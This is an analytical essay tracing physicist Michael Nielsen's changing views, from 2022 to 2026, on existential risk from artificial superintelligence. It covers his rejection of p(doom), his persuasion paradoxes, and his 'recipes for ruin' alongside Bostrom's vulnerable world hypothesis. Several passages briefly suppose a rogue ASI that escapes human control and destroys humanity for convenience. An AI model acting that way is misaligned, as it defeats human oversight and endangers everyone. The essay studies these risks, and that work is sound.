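# Michael Nielsen on how likely and how serious existential risk from AI is

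## Up to 2022: an early worry and a low opinion of AI safety work

Michael Nielsen is a physicist and writer at the Astera Institute, a non-profit that supports science and technology. He worked for years on quantum computing, wrote an early textbook on neural networks (the technique behind today's AI systems), and since 2023 has published several long essays on whether AI could destroy humanity or ruin it for good. He thinks it could, and he considers the danger serious but declines to give a probability. As late as June 2022, though, he wrote that he had a low opinion of most AI safety research, so a reader comparing that remark with the later essays could think he had changed his mind about the danger.

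People in this dispute often talk past one another, so the terms need defining first. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can rapidly learn to do nearly all human intellectual tasks about as well as an intelligent person, or better. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) can rapidly learn to do them far better. He adds that "better" must have a reasonably clear meaning for the task, which leaves poetry in a grey zone, and that people must not already be near the best possible performance, which rules out noughts and crosses. The definition concerns what a system can learn, and it includes no claim about how close present language models come to meeting it.

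An existential risk, which Nielsen usually shortens to "xrisk", is a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, distinguishes it from catastrophes that affect hundreds of millions or billions of people, but in a 2025 talk he uses the term for those too.

Loss of control, or rogue ASI, is the best-known route to such an end. *Which Future?* (2026), the text of a talk Nielsen gave at Astera, describes an ASI that pursues its own goals, becomes extremely powerful and destroys humanity because that is convenient, much as people have wiped out other species without malice. Alignment is the technical work meant to prevent this. It aims to make AI systems do what their users intend, without unwanted side effects, and refuse requests that the surrounding culture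 judges unsafe.

### From the textbook to OpenAI's founding meeting

Nielsen wrote his first neural network as a teenager, while trying and mostly failing to understand backpropagation, the algorithm these networks use to learn from their errors. He then went into physics and worked for a time on quantum computing at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He returned to AI often and concentrated on it from 2011 to 2015, when he wrote the textbook. Nielsen says that Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI, and Chris Olah, later a founder of Anthropic, credit the book with helping them enter the field.

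In 2015 Nielsen took part in OpenAI's founding meeting, but he then decided to stop working on neural networks and declined any further involvement. In 2018 he shared a house with the researchers Alec Radford and John Schulman, and saw Radford invent GPT-2, an early large language model. So he knew the technology well when he wrote disparagingly about AI safety in 2022.

### The fears he grew up with

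Nielsen dates his worry about ASI to his teens in the 1980s and calls it "very lowkey". He also worried about nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, acid rain, climate change, overpopulation, ecosystem collapse and oil running out. Many of his teachers were pessimists, and he absorbed some of their pessimism. At about fourteen he read *The Cold and the Dark*, a book by Carl Sagan, Paul Ehrlich and others on what a large nuclear war would do to life on Earth, and it strengthened his belief that such a war was likely. In an interview with Sina (2025), *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology*, he still remembered where he had been sitting when he finished it. A little later he read Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, on "grey goo", tiny self-replicating machines that run out of control.

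In his twenties, Nielsen noticed that many of the direst predictions had not come true, either because their timescales were longer than a decade or two or because people had found solutions. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which mattered a good deal to him because he grew up in Australia, where skin cancer is common. Urbanisation, birth control and better food production mostly defused the "population bomb", and some people now fear a shrinking population instead. Acid rain faded as a concern for reasons he says he only partly understands. He concluded that there is often "a type of hubris in pessimism", because people slide from "my friends and I know of no solution" to "there is no solution", even though very few of them would have foreseen the solutions that were found.

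This argument is hard to fault as a warning against overconfidence, since a forecaster's failure to imagine a way out is weak evidence that none exists. But it gives no assurance that a way out will turn up in time, and Nielsen's examples make it look stronger than it is. The ozone layer is recovering because people took the threat seriously and negotiated a treaty, a point Sina made to him about human ingenuity in general. Nuclear war is not a solved problem, and Nielsen does not claim it is. He wrote in 2023 that the world had only just escaped it so far, and in 2026 that the threat continues. The list also suffers from a selection effect, because nobody would be left to add a danger that had ended humanity, so a record of dangers survived will always look encouraging.

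Nielsen still applied the lesson to ASI. He writes that for decades he put the worry aside because he hoped and believed that unexpected progress of this kind would make it obsolete. He has never given up the principle, and he repeated it in the 2026 talk, though by then he was far more worried.

Nielsen's textbook, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, can be used to check these recollections because he wrote it at the time. In the appendix, *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, he says it is beyond serious doubt that people can build an intelligent computer. He expects those who deny this to look one day like the vitalists, who held that living things run on a special life force. He also says that nobody knows how to build one, and that "it's fun to speculate". He recounts how the mathematician Jack Schwartz sat silent while AI enthusiasts and sceptics argued, then gave what Nielsen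 calls a perfect response, that some of the developments under discussion might be a hundred Nobel prizes away.

The appendix makes a different case for optimism from the one about hubris. Nielsen argues that in research, unjustified optimism is often more productive than better justified pessimism, because the optimist at least tries things. This is sensible advice for choosing projects, where a bad guess wastes a few years, but it would be reckless for judging an existential risk. He did not use it that way, and the appendix never mentions existential risk. Looking back in 2023, he found it striking how muted the whole book was on the subject, with ASI discussed briefly and its dangers only in passing.

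### What he wrote and said in 2022

On June 2, 2022, Nielsen (2022) released long, rough notes on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. The movement supplied much of the money and many of the people for AI safety research. The notes are mainly about the moral demands it makes on its members, with a few sentences on AI. Near the end, Nielsen lists four subjects he chose to leave out, including existential risk and AI safety, and warns that a short account is easy to misread.

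Nielsen was broadly positive about work on existential risk in general, and admired a then-recent book on it by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher. But he wrote, "I think little of most work being done on AI safety". He made an exception for a few people doing good work, and called adjacent work on fairness, interpretability and explainability (the last two concern how a system reaches its outputs) very valuable. He therefore seems to have used "AI safety" to mean mainly the research that people took up out of fear of a superintelligence. In his summing-up he complained that the movement relied too much on online charisma, and that "flashy but insubstantial" discussion of existential risk, AI safety and the idea that we live in a computer simulation tended to crowd out more substantial work. He added that there were also good discussions of these topics.

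Nielsen is judging research and talk here, and he gives no estimate of the danger. Someone could have a low opinion of AI safety research because they see no danger, or because they see a grave one and think the researchers are getting nowhere. Nielsen's sentence is consistent with either view. He probably didn't think the whole subject was empty, since he praised Ord's book, which ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the coming century. A passage from the following year may explain what he disliked in the research. In it, he contrasts practical work on real systems, where success and failure are plain to see, with the "abstract philosophizing" common in much early work on ASI risk, where it is easier to fool yourself.

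He said more in August 2022 on *Critiquing Effective Altruism*, an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast. The other guest was Ajeya Cotra, who researched existential risk from AI at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of such work. Nielsen said that the effective altruists he had met a few years earlier often worked on cash transfers to the poor or on programmes in Africa, but that those he met now were much more likely to say they worked on AI safety. He called this "fashion", the result of a few organisations setting the agenda. He argued that either AI safety or poverty reduction had been the most important cause all along, so the movement had chosen wrongly at one time or the other, and that being so centralised had made the mistake worse.

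He admitted at once that the argument had a flaw and invited Cotra to find it. She replied that most people in the movement look for a portfolio of causes, since each area yields less as more people enter it. When the host, Spencer Greenberg, asked whether the shift towards AI reflected better judgement or just fashion and status, Nielsen declined to argue the point. He said that without the mistake, more people might have worked on AI safety earlier. He presented this as a drawback, which suggests that he did not think the cause worthless. But the remark was only one half of a hypothetical. He gave no view of how large the risk was in a conversation of more than two hours.

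He also said on the podcast that expected-value calculations, which weight each possible outcome by its probability, made sense to him only where people already understand the possibilities well. For the most important discoveries, he said, nobody at the time could have listed the possible outcomes, let alone weighted them. A funder in the 1660s would have had no way to calculate the expected value of supporting Isaac Newton. Nielsen was talking about philanthropy, and in 2023 he gave a different reason for refusing to state a probability of doom. But he already distrusted numbers of this sort before he had written anything substantial about ASI.

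### Four later accounts of the same years

Nielsen has since described his earlier views on four occasions, most recently when he withdrew his textbook. *Michael Nielsen takes down his free AI textbook after 13 years* (Winer, 2026) dates the withdrawal to November 27, 2026. The signed note that replaced the book, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (Nielsen, 2026), describes what he had expected while writing it.

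| Nielsen writing in | On the years up to 2015 | On the years after 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Had put his worry aside; was very optimistic about AI in the long run; thought major progress some way off | No separate account |
| December 2024 | AI was much of his work | Began in the second half of the 2010s to doubt the wisdom of such work |
| February 2026 | Thought existential risk concerning, but probably quite some way off; it was not his only reason for stopping | Could not shake a feeling that the long-run effects might be terrible |
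| November 2026 | Expected AGI to be many decades away and to bring remarkable benefits; thought people would probably meet the challenges as they arose | No account, except that his views have changed |

The accounts of the years up to 2015 agree with one another, and they agree with the appendix on how far off thinking machines were. The one discrepancy is that in November 2026 Nielsen recalls weakly believing in 2015 that AGI and ASI would need only a modest number of deep ideas beyond those already known, but in the appendix he wrote that "we're going to need many such ideas". He seems to remember his old opinion as a little closer to what later happened than it was, which is a reason to prefer texts from the time where they exist.

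He attributes his error about timing to underestimating how much money AI developers would raise. In 2015 he thought they might raise hundreds of millions of dollars by the mid-2020s, perhaps billions. By late 2026 he expected hundreds of billions to be available soon, and likely trillions. He puts the difference at a factor of perhaps 1,000, or about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Under Moore's law, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months to two years, so spending 1,000 times as much gives developers the same increase in computing power as waiting for ten doublings. He therefore estimates that AGI and ASI will come 15 to 20 years sooner than he expected.

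Nielsen's views in the late 2010s are harder to reconstruct. In 2023 he describes decades of hope that ended when major progress arrived, and mentions no doubts about working on AI. In 2024 and 2026 he reports having had such doubts soon after he left the field. Being "very optimistic about the long-run prospects" is hard to reconcile with feeling that the long-run effects "might well be terrible". The optimism may belong mostly to the years before 2015, and the 2023 essay may not separate the two periods. Or hindsight may have made the later accounts more pessimistic. In 2024 Nielsen explains his doubts by a downside that he says, in the present tense, is "all-too-plausible" to him, so he may have felt them more strongly when he wrote than he did in the late 2010s.

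The footnote of February 2026 counts against the suspicion that Nielsen's account is hindsight. He says there that existential risk was "certainly not solely" the reason he left AI, although it would have made a better story to say he left because he foresaw the danger. That candour makes the rest of the account easier to believe. His doubts were most likely real, but mild enough that he could make two rather long-winded criticisms of effective altruism's priorities, one in print and one aloud, without mentioning them.

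If so, Nielsen's view changed less after 2022 than the June remark suggests, at least on whether ASI could be an existential danger. He had faintly believed it could be since his teens. He understates the change when he says in 2023 that only the urgency was different. He had also expected somebody to solve the problem, but by 2023 he thought it was getting rapidly worse. The two changes are connected, because unforeseen solutions take time to appear and he now believed there was much less time.

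His opinion of the field also improved, but only partly. At first he had, "rather snottily", blamed the weakness of the arguments about ASI risk on poor work, but he came to think that the questions are intrinsically very difficult. He conceded this about the arguments for and against the risk, but not about alignment research as a whole, to which he went on to raise new objections. He looked at the subject again because he was stunned by ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November 2022, almost six months after the notes on effective altruism, and by GPT-4, which followed in March 2023. He set aside a few weeks in 2023 to decide what he thought about existential risk, but needed several months.

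## 2023: a serious risk, but no probability of doom

Nielsen published the result of those months, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, on September 18, 2023. He called it his first in-depth exploration of the subject. He thought GPT-4 fell well short of ASI but made the question urgent. He wanted to digest what others had written and add a few ideas of his own. He thanked 32 people for conversations and expected many of them to disagree with him. The 32 included Katja Grace, who had published counterarguments to the basic case for existential risk from AI, and Toby Ord.

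The essay is an imaginary interview in which Nielsen answers a nameless questioner, who says the kind of thing people had been saying to him ("I can't believe you take this ASI xrisk stuff seriously!"). He had struggled to write a conventional essay or paper, and came to think that those forms imply more confidence than most discussions of ASI risk deserve. In an interview he can concede a point and carry on. For example, when the questioner complains that he has not yet given an argument for existential risk, he agrees. But because he writes both parts, nobody presses him when an answer is incomplete.

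Nielsen believes there is an existential risk from ASI. He has no "strong feelings about how large that risk is", except that it is large enough to take very seriously. He expects ASI to be both the most dangerous and the most enabling technology humanity has ever developed. He doubts that his arguments will change anyone's mind.

### Why he rejects "probability of doom"

The questioner then asks for Nielsen's probability of doom, often written p(doom), a single number for the chance that AI leads to existential catastrophe. Nielsen calls the concept "badly misleading", because humanity's future depends on what people choose to do. Some choices would make doom extremely unlikely, while others would make it almost inevitable within decades, even without ASI. Nuclear weapons or engineered viruses could probably cause it, though he concedes in a footnote that some people doubt either could kill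 everyone. He thinks the task is to work out which choices lead to a flourishing world and then make them, and a single number doesn't help with that.

Nielsen also became frustrated with p(doom) after routinely hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as though their own decisions had no bearing on the outcome. He calls it a "conceptual hazard", adapting Bostrom's term "information hazard", meaning that merely using the concept may lead someone to think badly. He suspects it is mainly useful as marketing, because when a respected person announces a very high or very low figure, other people stop and ask why. He dislikes concepts that are good for marketing but bad for understanding, because he expects a shared misunderstanding to lead to shared mistakes.

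Some invented numbers, which are not Nielsen's, make the difficulty easier to see. Suppose the risk of doom is 50% if AI developers race one another and 2% if they proceed cautiously, and a forecaster thinks the two courses equally likely. The forecaster's p(doom) is the average of the two risks, weighted by the chance of each course:

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 2% = 26%

A second forecaster thinks the risk is 26% whichever course developers take, and so reports the same figure. Nobody could tell from their answers that the first believes caution would remove almost all of the danger while the second believes it would achieve nothing. If news then convinces the first forecaster that a race is 80% likely, that forecaster's figure rises to about 40%, despite learning nothing new about how dangerous AI is.

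Whether the blended figure is reasonable depends on who is using it. An onlooker can reasonably guess how likely developers are to race, but the head of an AI company who makes the same guess is partly predicting their own decision. Most employees are somewhere in between, since one engineer's resignation will hardly change the odds, and their fatalism may partly reflect how little each of them controls. But as a group they control a good deal, so Nielsen's complaint is fair when applied to them collectively.

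The obvious fix is to give a separate probability for each course. The 50% and the 2% are both meaningful, and somebody choosing between the two courses needs to know them. One early reader of the essay replied to Nielsen with such a pair, putting the chance that any human will be alive in 100 years at 7% as things stood and 98% if all AI research somehow stopped. Another reader pointed out that people sensibly ask whether their country will win a war, even though the answer depends heavily on what the country does.

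Nielsen's objection doesn't apply to conditional probabilities of this kind. He relies on them himself when he describes catastrophe as "almost inevitable" under some choices and "extremely unlikely" under others. He gives no argument for the second, more optimistic claim, and at the end of the essay he is frustrated that he still doesn't know what to do about the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is much the same whatever humanity chooses would lose little by quoting a single number.

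Nielsen does give a conditional estimate of when AGI will arrive. He compares "How long to AGI?" to small talk about the weather and says the question has the same fault as p(doom). But he then gives a range of a few years to a few decades, assuming no major change of attitude among the technocratic class, no especially restrictive policies, and no major war or other disaster. He could have estimated the chance of doom on the same conditions, but the imagined questioner never asks him to, and he doesn't explain why he gives no figure. He probably thinks nobody has arguments good enough to support one. That objection would be separate from the one about choices, and it would apply to conditional probabilities too.

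Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer who expects ASI to kill everyone, is far more pessimistic than Nielsen but also rejects p(doom). In remarks reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he complains that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up AI timelines at parties, only for them to start trading p(doom). He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. To answer, they have to say what they think the danger depends on, which is close to what Nielsen wants.

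The online essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* criticizes the term for a different reason, its ambiguity. It can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years or within two hundred, or the chance that people die shortly after somebody builds AGI, and these probabilities could differ enormously. A careful definition would remove the ambiguity but would not satisfy Nielsen, because even a precisely defined p(doom) averages over choices that people have yet to make.

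### The three persuasion paradoxes

Nielsen gives three reasons why it is hard to argue well about existential risk from ASI, and calls them persuasion paradoxes. The first is that the most direct way to show that something could end humanity is to describe, step by step, how it would happen, but each added step makes the catastrophe easier to bring about. Working instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would be far more convincing than a guess that an ASI might discover some, but nobody should publish them or even look for them. He compares this to your boss asking you to argue that you should be fired, when "strategic incompetence" is a good response. An AI investor had complained to him that the "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. Nielsen understands the frustration, but he thinks the vagueness is something to celebrate and preserve.

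Nielsen has since acted on this himself. His talk at Astera in January 2026 included a section on specific viruses that could cause pandemics, which he cut from the published text although everything in it was public knowledge. He explains there that critics can call a discussion of risk too vague if it omits such details and irresponsible if it includes them, and that omitting them is better.

One early reader replied that a good argument needs nowhere near as much detail as a blueprint. The reply has some merit, and an example that Nielsen gives later supports it. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes how scientists who had been working towards "mirror" bacteria, built from mirror images of ordinary molecules, warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such organisms, and publicly abandoned the work. They made a serious case without having built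 the bacteria or published a recipe for them.

In December 2024, Nielsen granted that it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument for a claimed threat. He offered as a model the warning that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein gave President Roosevelt, which made specific claims about which materials would undergo fission and how a runaway reaction would follow. But their warning also helped to start the American atomic bomb programme, so it illustrates his first paradox.

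The second paradox is that a strong enough argument for existential risk will probably lead people to avert it. Nielsen imagines that around 1940 someone had publicised a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire. Governments would have been much less likely to build the weapons, and the fire would never have happened. (Physicists did investigate in 1946 whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the air, and concluded that it would not.) He also gives a real example, climate change. When he wrote, the use of renewable energy was typically growing by about 15% a year, compared with a few percent at most for fossil fuels, and he attributes part of the difference to fear of warming.

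This paradox seems the least troublesome of the three. It undermines a flat prediction of disaster, but a warning that disaster will come unless people change course is still true after they change it. The paradox does more damage to the track record people use to judge warnings, because a warning that people heeded can later look like a false alarm. A sceptic's list of disasters that never happened may include some of these heeded warnings, such as the one about the ozone layer.

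The third paradox is that any route to catastrophe people can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence. Novelists have a similar problem when they write characters much cleverer than themselves, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called it "an opaque wall across the future". Nielsen adds that the wall is not completely opaque, since an ASI could not prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or break the laws of physics, and probably could not find fast solutions to the hard computing problems called NP-complete. When he restated the paradoxes in 2024, he reversed their order and singled out this one as the biggest barrier.

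The third paradox limits only what people can describe. A Go player can be quite sure of losing to the best programs without being able to name one of their winning moves. Similarly, someone could have good reason to think that an ASI would achieve its goals without having any idea how. That reason would have to come from a general account of what such systems can do and what goals they would have, and people disagree about both.

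Nielsen mostly presents the paradoxes as obstacles to arguing for the risk, but in a footnote he says they also cause problems for sceptics. The lack of a detailed, concrete scenario is normally a reasonable argument against a supposed danger, and he would accept it for meteor strikes or natural pandemics. The argument is much weaker when worried people have good reason to keep quiet. He thinks the second paradox causes sceptics a similar but milder difficulty, and that the third obviously hampers both sides. A sceptic can't rule out in advance every plan that a far more intelligent system might think of.

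Nielsen says the paradoxes would hold even if fears about ASI were "total baloney", so they are not evidence for the danger. They would make a groundless fear as hard to refute as a sound one. A reader who accepts them should therefore become less confident about the size of the risk, but has no reason to become more worried.

### Weak arguments and strong concern

Nielsen judged in 2023 that the arguments for and against existential risk from ASI "aren't very good". He contrasts them with the case for time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks in Einstein's theory of relativity. He recoiled from the idea as a teenager, but a mass of facts eventually forced him to accept it. Physicists settled the matter quickly and never split into opposing tribes, whereas AI experts have split this way over existential risk. He saw these experts change their minds about small things, but hardly ever about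 whether the risk was large, except when their friends held a different view. Many seemed to choose a position by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest". He thinks this is often a sensible response to weak evidence, and compares the debate to the long dispute over what happens in a quantum measurement, where very able people have also made little progress.

Another writer who discussed the essay that week offered a simpler explanation. People doubt the risk for different reasons, so an argument that answers one person's doubt seems irrelevant or stupid to everyone else. If so, some of the arguments may be better than they appear to any one reader.

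Nielsen names several books that argue for extraordinary risks from AI, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and says he is somewhat surprised to have found nothing of similar depth arguing that the risks are ordinary ones that humanity knows how to handle. The rebuttals he found often consisted of ridicule. He acknowledges that "the sky is not falling" is not an obvious subject for a long book, but he hopes somebody will write one.

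Nielsen can consistently find the arguments on both sides weak and still be as worried as he is, because in 2023 he doesn't claim that doom is likely. Weak arguments can't support a confident "no" any more than a confident "yes", and when everybody could die, being unable to rule that out is reason enough to take the risk seriously. Nielsen never sets this out as a calculation, which fits what he said in 2022 about expected values. He also writes that if the worriers are wrong, slowing AI down may be a great loss to humanity.

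This reasoning supports taking the risk seriously, but it can't explain why Nielsen is so much more worried than other people who know the same weak arguments. His extra worry rests on intuition, as he openly acknowledges. In 2024 he writes that people acquire different intuitions from thousands of hours of expert training, and that he would have to convey "an entire culture" to argue properly for his own. In the 2025 talk he attributes the disagreement to people's different thresholds for conviction and how comfortable they are with reasoning that rests partly on toy models, which are deliberately simplified. He finds the scenarios compelling enough for deep concern despite their uncertainties.

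Nielsen compares the disagreement over ASI to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about warming because they believed different toy models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus came in the 1980s and 1990s. The comparison shows well that competent people can disagree for decades without either side being foolish, but it doesn't help determine which side is right about ASI. Nielsen also thinks ASI is the harder case, because physical models can plausibly predict the climate, whereas an ASI might act in a decisive way nobody could foresee.

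By 2025 Nielsen had gone further, saying these arguments were good enough to oblige anyone working on AGI to investigate the risk with deep seriousness, and to act on it even against their own short-term interests. The duty to investigate fits what he wrote in 2023, because an argument can be strong enough to require investigation without settling the question. The duty to act needs more support, because giving up a career is a large sacrifice to ask for on the basis of toy models. Without even a rough, conditional probability, it is hard for others to judge whether the risk he has in mind is big enough to justify that sacrifice.

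## 2023 to 2026: how likely he thinks each step to catastrophe is

Nielsen has said how likely he finds many of the steps to catastrophe, though he has never given an overall probability. In the scenario he writes about most, somebody builds ASI, which greatly speeds up science and so finds a "recipe for ruin", his term for a simple, cheap and easily followed way for a person or small group to cause destruction on the scale of civilization. Safeguards then fail to keep the recipe from people, and somebody uses it. He also worries about an ASI that escapes human control, which could cause such destruction on its own.

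### When ASI might arrive

In September 2023 Nielsen thought people were likely to make ASI "within three decades, perhaps much sooner", unless a disaster or a major effort to slow down prevented it. In December 2024 he guessed that ASI was most likely one to three decades away, with a considerable chance of it coming sooner or later, but said he held the guess weakly. He told Sina in March 2025 that he didn't know how long it would take, but that it was plausibly not long. In *Notes on deep atheism* (May 2025), he thought it likely that ASI was "years or decades away". The February 2026 talk gives no date.

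These estimates hardly differ. Three decades after the 2023 essay is 2053, and the range he gave in 2024 runs from 2034 to 2054. If anything, his estimate moved slightly later, because in 2024 he allowed a considerable chance that the wait would be longer than three decades. So his published dates don't explain why his language about recipes for ruin became stronger over the same years.

### How much ASI would speed up science

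Much of Nielsen's concern is here, which he finds uncomfortable after a career spent largely on how to make science go faster. In 2023 he described three barriers that even an ASI would face.

The intellectual barrier is that some discoveries are very hard to think of. Many problems in design and mathematics have answers that are easy to check but hard to find, and an ASI could be far better at them than any person while being far from knowing everything. The resource barrier is that some discoveries need expensive equipment. Very clever physicists still had to build an enormous accelerator to look for the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, although good detectors probably lowered the cost.

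Nielsen has most to say about the experimental barrier. He argues that someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power still couldn't deduce how the human body works, because it depends on accidents of evolution. The theory might show that DNA is possible, but only observation can show that human cells use it. The same is true of the climate and psychology. He therefore sides with the experienced scientists who call it ridiculous to think that an ASI could make every discovery just by thinking.

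When people already have an accurate theory, though, they can discover a lot by thinking. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, was implicit in existing ideas about computing before anyone noticed it. Nielsen expects that known theories contain many more such surprises and that ASI will eventually find many of them. He says he doesn't know when an ASI could do so. Physicists have studied water from first principles for decades and, as far as he knows, still can't derive the equations of its flow from quantum mechanics.

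He wrote on Twitter that a superintelligence in 1800 couldn't have worked out how to make nuclear weapons by thought alone. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the Sun was enough of a clue, since nobody could explain what powered it. Nielsen accepted that very intelligent minds can sometimes deduce a lot from little evidence. But suspecting that huge explosions are possible is much less than knowing how to cause one.

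By December 2024 Nielsen believed that ASI would remove many of today's bottlenecks and greatly speed up science, but that new bottlenecks would appear. In 2026 he saw "very early signs" that this speedup might happen, and spoke of ASI discovering unknown threats ten, a hundred or more times faster. He offered no argument for those figures and said the subject needed a separate talk.

His account of the barriers suggests that the speed-up would be uneven. In *Could Powerful AI Break Our Fragile World?*, a June 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he suggested that AI had succeeded early with proteins because scientists had already built a large, well-kept databank about them. An ASI would presumably go fastest where good data or theory already exists. A dangerous discovery that depended on unrecorded facts would still need laboratory work, which takes time and which other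 people might notice.

### Whether recipes for ruin exist

Nielsen separates this question from AI by having people imagine asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe that a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month could use to build a world-destroying device without arousing suspicion. The answer depends on what is physically possible with today's technology. He likes the oracle because people who hear about an ASI with godlike powers tend to object that no ASI could do such things. With the oracle, they have to decide whether a recipe exists before they argue about whether an ASI could find it.

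Nielsen uses Ice-9, an imaginary substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, to argue that great destruction doesn't always need a great deal of energy, as many people feel it must. Ice-9 is a form of water that is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more Ice-9. A single crystal in the sea would freeze all the oceans and kill much of life on Earth. This would take little added energy, because the crystal rearranges existing water into a form with similar energy.

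Fire works in a similar way. A dropped match can burn down a town by releasing energy that the fuel already holds. In 2025 Nielsen called fire a "prototype recipe for ruin" and said that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection and lost $55 billion to fires, together about 1.9% of GDP. He thinks it is mostly luck that fire isn't a full recipe for ruin, since it would spread far more easily if the air held much more oxygen.

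Energy is also cheap. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculated that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 as electricity. The explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, or somewhat more than a million kilowatt-hours, which he priced at a wholesale rate of five cents each. So even where destruction takes a lot of energy, the price of energy offers little protection.

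A better objection is that if anything like Ice-9 were possible, it would have formed by chance at some time in the Earth's history. Nielsen finds this reassuring about the risk of making such a material by accident, but much less reassuring about the risk of someone designing one. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of parts. In an example that isn't Nielsen's, a structure that depends on 300 yes-or-no choices has about 10⁹⁰ versions, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Only a tiny fraction of them could ever be produced by chance, but a designer who understood the material could go directly to the dangerous ones.

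Something a little like Ice-9 did once arise by chance. About 2.4 billion years ago, bacteria that gave off oxygen transformed the atmosphere, very likely poisoning many other forms of life and causing a mass extinction. This shows that microscopic, self-copying things can remake a planet. But the bacteria took far longer than Ice-9 would, and a catastrophe that unfolds over geological time is too slow for a terrorist to use.

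Together, the examples refute the claim that recipes for ruin are impossible in principle. But they don't show that any exists, because ice-9 is fictional and people have learned to live with fire.

Nielsen at first took the existence of such recipes to be a fact about physics, but by December 2023 he thought that the same discovery could be ruinous in one setting and harmless in another. A disease that devastates one population, for example, may do nothing to another that is immune. The order of inventions also matters, because a defence may arrive before or after the weapon it stops. The worst case would be a recipe that is extremely hard to defend against in any setting, which Nielsen calls "dominant". He thinks it implausible that there is a cheap way to make a large black hole, but plausible that somebody could make self-replicating "grey goo" that would be hard to stop.

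### How his version differs from Bostrom's

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom had already named the idea that some discovery would wreck civilization by default. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no world body can reliably solve global problems, and people have many different motives, including, for a few, a wish to destroy.

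Bostrom's definition doesn't require the technology to be cheap or easy. One of his types of vulnerability, "easy nukes", is close to a recipe for ruin. But he also includes weapons that would give a great power an incentive to strike first, damage to which millions of people each contribute slightly, such as a much worse form of global warming, and experiments that accidentally destroy the world. Nielsen acknowledged in June 2025 that his version, which requires a cheap and easy recipe, was "slightly different and more extreme".

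Bostrom and Nielsen also set different thresholds for the damage. Bostrom counts any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade, and treats extinction as a separate version of the hypothesis. Nielsen's threshold for a recipe for ruin varies. In December 2023 it could end humanity "or at least wreak catastrophic world-changing damage". A year later it had to do "catastrophic damage to humanity". In April 2025 it had to end humanity or kill, say, more than 90% of people, and in February 2026 it had to end humanity.

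Nielsen also fears what people might do to prevent such destruction. He wrote in 2023 that if causing mass destruction were as easy as buying a gun at Walmart, he would expect at least surveillance, unrest and authoritarian rule as bad as Stalin's or worse, and he called that the optimistic scenario.

### From "extremely concerned" to "very likely"

Nielsen's wording on recipes for ruin became stronger over two and a half years, but the claims he attached it to changed as well.

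| Source | His words | What they refer to |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen, September 2023 | "extremely concerned" | That recipes for ruin exist and a near-future ASI could find them |
| Nielsen, December 2023 | takes it "seriously" | Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis |
| Nielsen, December 2024 | "likely to one day be discovered" | Recipes for catastrophic damage, if discovery continues under existing institutions |
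| Nielsen, April 2025 | "likely true" | His own, more extreme version of the hypothesis |
| Nielsen, February 2026 | "both distressing and very likely" | Finding very simple technologies that would end humanity |

"Extremely concerned" doesn't express a probability, since someone could reasonably be extremely concerned about a 5% chance that humanity ends. The change to "likely" in 2024 may therefore only be plainer wording for the same view. The 2023 essay supports this reading, because in it Nielsen strongly doubts the hope that no such recipes exist, which comes close to calling them likely. But three months later he praised Bostrom for leaving the question open while warning that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false.

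The step from "likely" to "very likely" looks more like a real rise, especially because the 2026 wording concerns the end of humanity and the 2024 wording only catastrophic damage. But the evidence is a single phrase in a talk, and he cites no discovery that changed his mind. Soon afterwards he says that "how vulnerable is the world?" is a better question than whether the hypothesis is true or false. In 1900, he says, the great powers could not have wiped out humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources, and by 2026 smaller actors could plausibly cause world-changing destruction with far fewer resources. He probably believed much the same thing throughout and became more willing to say it, though his estimate may have risen slightly at the end.

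By 2025 he had certainly gone further than Bostrom, who called even his weaker hypothesis an open question.

### Four hopes

In 2023 Nielsen listed four hopes, any one of which would be enough to prevent catastrophe from recipes for ruin. Perhaps the recipes don't exist, or ASIs can't work them out, or guardrails will stop people from learning them, or nobody will want to use one or be able to. He has "strong doubts about all these".

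Nielsen concedes that ASI might transform science and still not find the recipes for the foreseeable future, because the gap between what people know and a complete understanding of the universe is probably enormous. He offers only his intuition that a near-future ASI will be "perfectly capable" of finding them. This step needs more support, because a recipe that is easy to follow may be extremely hard to find.

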